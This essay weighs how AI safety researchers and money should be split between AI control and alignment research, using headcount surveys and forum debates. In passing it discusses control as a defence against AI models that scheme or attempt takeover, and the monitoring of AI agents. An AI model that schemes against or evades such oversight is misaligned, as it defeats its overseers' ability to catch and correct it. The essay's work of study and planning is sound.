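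In January 2024 Redwood Research called for investing at least as much in control as in alignment. It argued that developers could start applying control right away and substantially reduce the risk from scheming without technical breakthroughs, so both research and policy commitments had a good chance of succeeding.

Xu reasoned that researchers should move between the fields until an extra unit of research in either one lowers the chance of catastrophe by the same amount. He guessed that his readers would then divide about equally between the two, and that each alignment researcher among them had roughly a 45% chance of doing more good in control. Together, the guesses imply that about 91% of the readers he had in mind were working on alignment, since 45% of those alignment researchers would have to switch to reach an equal split.

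When Wentworth objected that useful work has to remove a bottleneck, Xu replied that priorities should depend on how much the next piece of work reduces the risk, not on how large the problem is. He also doubted that anyone could predict the bottlenecks in such an uncertain project by thinking about it. He argued that so few people had worked on control that more work would be worthwhile just to find out where the bottlenecks were. That was a good argument in October 2024, but it weakens as the field grows, because the early work should already have revealed some of them.

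In the discussion of Xu's advice in *Mark Xu's Shortform*, Greenblatt suggested that about 20% of all AI safety effort, and perhaps 30% of the safety work inside AI companies, should go to research aimed specifically at black-box control. These figures exclude related work, such as making AIs more useful for alignment research, which he also wanted more of. Shlegeris later defended a similar figure, 20% of safety research, against Wentworth.

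Harris wanted eight alignment researchers for every control researcher. He guessed that alignment work would do about four times as much good as control work if the two fields had equal numbers of people. Control has about a quarter as many people as alignment, which makes each extra person more valuable. But he expected control to run out of good ideas about twice as fast, so he only doubled his estimate of its value to account for its smaller size. That left alignment with a twofold advantage, which seems to be why he wanted to double the present ratio of roughly 4:1.

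The result depends heavily on Harris's guess about how quickly each field runs out of ideas. If an extra researcher's value falls in proportion to the size of the field, control's small size would almost exactly cancel alignment's fourfold advantage, and the present split would be about right. Harris had no measurement of this rate for either field and described his guess as intuition.

Two of Harris's readers preferred lower ratios of alignment to control researchers. One suggested between 3:1 and 4:1, partly because AI companies already want to improve near-term alignment for both safety and commercial reasons, so outsiders add less by pushing for it. Harris admitted he had not allowed for this. He meant his 8:1 ratio to cover everyone, including company staff, so if companies had 16 alignment researchers for each control researcher, people outside the companies should aim for something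 nearer 5:1. The other reader suggested 2:1 or 3:1, because control methods also catch cheating by imperfect models long before a takeover is possible, and researchers can judge control work more easily.

These proposals are hard to compare because they divide up different groups of people. The table applies each proposal to Harris's estimate of 750 technical safety researchers at established organisations.

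| Division | Control | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's estimate of the present | 40 | 180 |
| Equal split of those 220 people | 110 | 110 |
| 20% of all 750 people on control | 150 | not specified |
| 3:1 to 4:1 among the 220 | 44 to 55 | 165 to 176 |
| 8:1 with control unchanged | 40 | 320 |

Giving control 20% of all safety research would put more people on it than giving it half of the research in control and alignment combined. A ratio of 3:1 or 4:1 would mean slightly more control research than there is now. Harris, who argued most directly for a higher ratio, would find the extra alignment researchers in other safety fields, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), rather than ask control researchers to leave.

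### What companies will pay for anyway

A researcher outside the AI companies also has to consider what the companies will do without help. In Xu's thread, Michael Dickens argued that companies already have good reasons to work on control, because they can earn more from an AI they can control, and that non-profits and independent researchers should therefore do work that companies would neglect. Harris's reader made the same argument about alignment and reached the opposite conclusion.

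A company profits from an AI that behaves well for its customers, and from monitoring that catches the AI's ordinary mistakes. It has much less commercial reason to test its safeguards against an AI that schemes, or to pay for theories about aligning a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Companies therefore neglect some control research and some alignment research. An independent funder could reasonably support the neglected work in both fields and leave the more profitable work to companies.

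### How many people work on each

Harris estimated that 5% to 6% of technical safety researchers work on control and 20% to 25% on alignment. When he also counted independent researchers, people on fellowships and university groups, he got about 100 people on control and 300 on alignment out of 1,500, which lowers the ratio of alignment to control researchers from 4.5:1 to 3:1.

Harris started from a survey by Stephen McAleese, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), and adjusted its numbers himself. McAleese counted 604 full-time technical researchers at 67 active organisations, along with about 500 people in areas such as policy and advocacy, and found that the technical field was growing by 21% a year. At that rate it would have about 730 people by September 2026, so Harris's total of 750 is plausible.

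The estimate for control is much less certain. McAleese put only two organisations under control, Redwood with ten people and Luthien with one, which together make up less than 2% of the technical total. But he gave each organisation a single category, so he counted all 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute as evaluation researchers and all 40 at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, even though both have control teams. He put Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous research. Harris's estimate of 40 would require another 29 control researchers from outside Redwood and Luthien. That would be about a quarter of the staff McAleese listed at those three larger organisations, which is possible but hard to check.

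Harris's figure for alignment involves just as much judgement, because McAleese has no general alignment category. McAleese spreads people who might belong in one across headings such as language-model safety, value learning and agent foundations (the theoretical study of how goal-directed AIs would reason and act).

McAleese estimated each organisation's size from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and called the final number "an intuitive guess". One reader said Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for earlier years since his previous survey, and suggested the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations and changed how he estimated past staffing, which would explain at least part of the increase. He also acknowledged many company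 employees might work on safety only some of the time.

That last problem could greatly change the ratio. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of research in the field, estimated that more than 500 full-time workers were "in some sense" doing what it called iterative alignment. This means adjusting a model's behaviour until it does what its developers want, and the teams that prepare models for release do most of it. If all of these people count as alignment researchers, there are more than 12 of them for each of Harris's 40 control researchers, and the field has already passed the ratio he wanted. If they don't count because they are mainly improving a product, the ratio returns to between 3:1 and 4.5:1.

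In the catalogue, Arb Research also listed control as one of 13 safety teams at Anthropic. At Google DeepMind, a single team handled both control and tests of alignment. The list for OpenAI had no team with control in its name, although by April 2026 the company was monitoring its own coding agents. Counting control teams would therefore miss some of the people who do control work, and knowing that a team exists tells us little about its size.

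### Where the money goes

There is even less public information about money. Arb Research named the funders of many kinds of research but rarely gave the amounts. The industry pays for most iterative alignment. Research on removing dangerous knowledge from models, which could help with either alignment or control, also has support from the UK and Canadian AI safety institutes and from charitable funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The reviewers found a 2024 figure of £1.3 billion for all of Google DeepMind, but it left out most of the company's spending, including the computing for its Gemini models, and did not separate out safety.

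The UK institute's accounts would be especially useful because it both employs control researchers and funds research elsewhere. A breakdown would have to cover both staff and grants, since it could spend most of its grants on alignment while its staff worked mainly on control, or the reverse.

If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, Harris's 40 control researchers cost roughly $12 million a year and his 180 alignment researchers cost $54 million. At that rate, the billion dollars in the two-stage example would pay for control research at its present size for more than 80 years, so the example is a poor guide to what the next million-dollar grant would achieve. These estimates leave out computing, which can cost more than salaries when researchers train or monitor large models.

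### Research that serves both aims

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, replying to Xu, doubted that researchers could divide themselves between alignment and control. He gave a few examples that clearly belonged to one side. He classed theoretical work on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge who is right, as alignment, and taking away a model's internet access as control.

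But he thought most of the topics he listed could be either. They included interpretability, AI models that criticise other models' work, searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, capability tests, and methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Shah thought control research also stood out for describing the danger in unusually concrete terms and trying to provide assurance even in the worst case. He suspected that Xu might be asking people to work in that style more often, which would be a more controversial request than asking them to change topics. Shah liked control and wanted more effort spent on it, but he thought Xu's recommendation was too strong.

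Greenblatt said he had made the same point about Xu's draft. He preferred to sort the reasons for thinking an AI is safe, but he still defended his 20% because some research has to assume that the AI is hostile. He also thought that researchers who already had an alignment argument for their work should be about as keen to work out the control argument for it.

Control and alignment research can be hard to tell apart, as an exchange between Harris and one of his readers shows. The reader argued that the most fruitful interpretability research had followed the control style, by testing its techniques on models deliberately made to misbehave. Harris agreed about interpretability but thought this showed more about the technique than about the value of control. The reader also cited research on getting good answers from a model when nobody has labelled the right ones. He or she wanted to test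 these methods on cases designed to make them fail, and saw this as another success for the control approach. Harris thought it was still alignment research, with adversarial tests. The two could therefore report the same project under different headings in a survey.

In McAleese's survey, the organisations listed under interpretability and evaluations have 222 staff, about as many as Harris counted in control and alignment combined. Many of those interpretability and evaluations staff could move closer to control or alignment without changing jobs. A survey of researchers' main fields would not record that movement, though a survey of which argument for safety their work supports might record a great deal of it.

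Shah thought the distinction made sense for a company's plans, though in 2024 companies had said very little about theirs. Google DeepMind has since published its control roadmap, and other companies have described some of their monitoring. Spending on those plans is easier to classify than research. A company that uses one AI to check another's actions is spending money on control, wherever the technique came from, and it could report how much it spends on computing and how much the checks slow its systems down.

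### Whether control takes people from alignment

McAleese estimates that the number of safety researchers doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, so newcomers could have filled every control job without any alignment researcher leaving. If the field continues to grow at 21% a year, it will gain about 127 people in the next year, roughly three times the number Harris counted in control.

Some control researchers probably came from outside AI safety. Xu pointed out that security specialists had long worked on related problems, such as stopping employees from stealing data or leaking national secrets. The speakers described in *ControlConf 2026* included Tanya Verma, who proposed secure hardware for outside audits, and a professor who talked about data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data. The conference drew 200 people, five times Harris's narrow count of control researchers,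 so many attendees probably had other main jobs. But attending a conference does not necessarily mean joining the field, and a new control researcher might have chosen alignment if control had not existed.

Going by Harris's two counts, newcomers may be more drawn to control than people at established organisations are. Subtracting the narrow count from the wide one leaves 60 people on control and 120 on alignment among independent researchers, fellows and university groups. That is two people on alignment for each one on control, compared with 4.5 at established organisations. If those people later find permanent jobs in the same fields, control's share will grow. But both counts are rough estimates, so the difference between them is even less reliable, and fellows often change subjects.

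Redwood is a clearer case of people changing direction. It opened in 2021 and published its first control paper in 2023, so it must have moved staff from earlier projects. But alignment may not have been the main alternative to control there. Shlegeris wrote in Xu's thread that he had seriously considered working to prevent people from building catastrophically dangerous AI instead, and that he had no very strong opinion about whether control was better.

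Some people also use control research to do alignment research. Another participant in the thread was trying to start an organisation to automate alignment research and planned to use control methods to make its own AI systems safer. A survey might count this as an alignment group losing staff time to control, even though the group hoped the control work would help it make progress on alignment.

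Both fields are small compared with the rest of the industry. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large companies it compared. One reader of McAleese's survey calculated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that continued for three years, there would be at least 2.2 times as many of them as today, while technical safety would be less than 1.8 times its current size. An engineer who joins a control team instead of a product team adds to safety research without taking anyone from alignment.

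### What would show displacement

Control could draw researchers away from alignment even while both fields grow. Suppose that over two years control grew from 10 people to 40 and alignment from 150 to 180. If alignment would have reached 200 without control, then 20 of the 30 new control researchers would otherwise have gone into alignment, even though nobody changed jobs.

Estimating that missing growth requires knowing what people would otherwise have done. Fellowship programmes could ask applicants for their second choice. If 30 people chose control, and 12 of them would otherwise have chosen alignment, 10 another kind of safety research and 8 a job outside safety, then alignment lost 12 people to control and the safety field gained 8. Companies could ask new members of their control teams the same question. Where control and alignment compete for the same grants, a funder could check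 which proposal just missed out each time it funded control. It would also need to know whether donors had given extra money because they liked control, since that money might never have been available for alignment.

Neither the survey nor the catalogue contains this kind of information. Arb Research used only public sources and spent about two hours on each entry. McAleese did estimate staffing for past years, but he assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. His figures therefore show ten control researchers at Redwood from 2021, two years before its first control paper, so they can't be used to tell when anyone moved.

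Better data would also need to show which kind of alignment research people left. Ten people would be 2% of the 500 or so who improve the behaviour of current models, and the layered formula suggests that losing them would matter even less if control works well. Losing ten people from the theory of superintelligence would be far more serious, because McAleese listed only eight people at active organisations devoted to agent foundations, plus four doing other theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center. The largest agent foundations group in his survey, ten people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, closed in 2024, and he now lists the institute under advocacy, not control.
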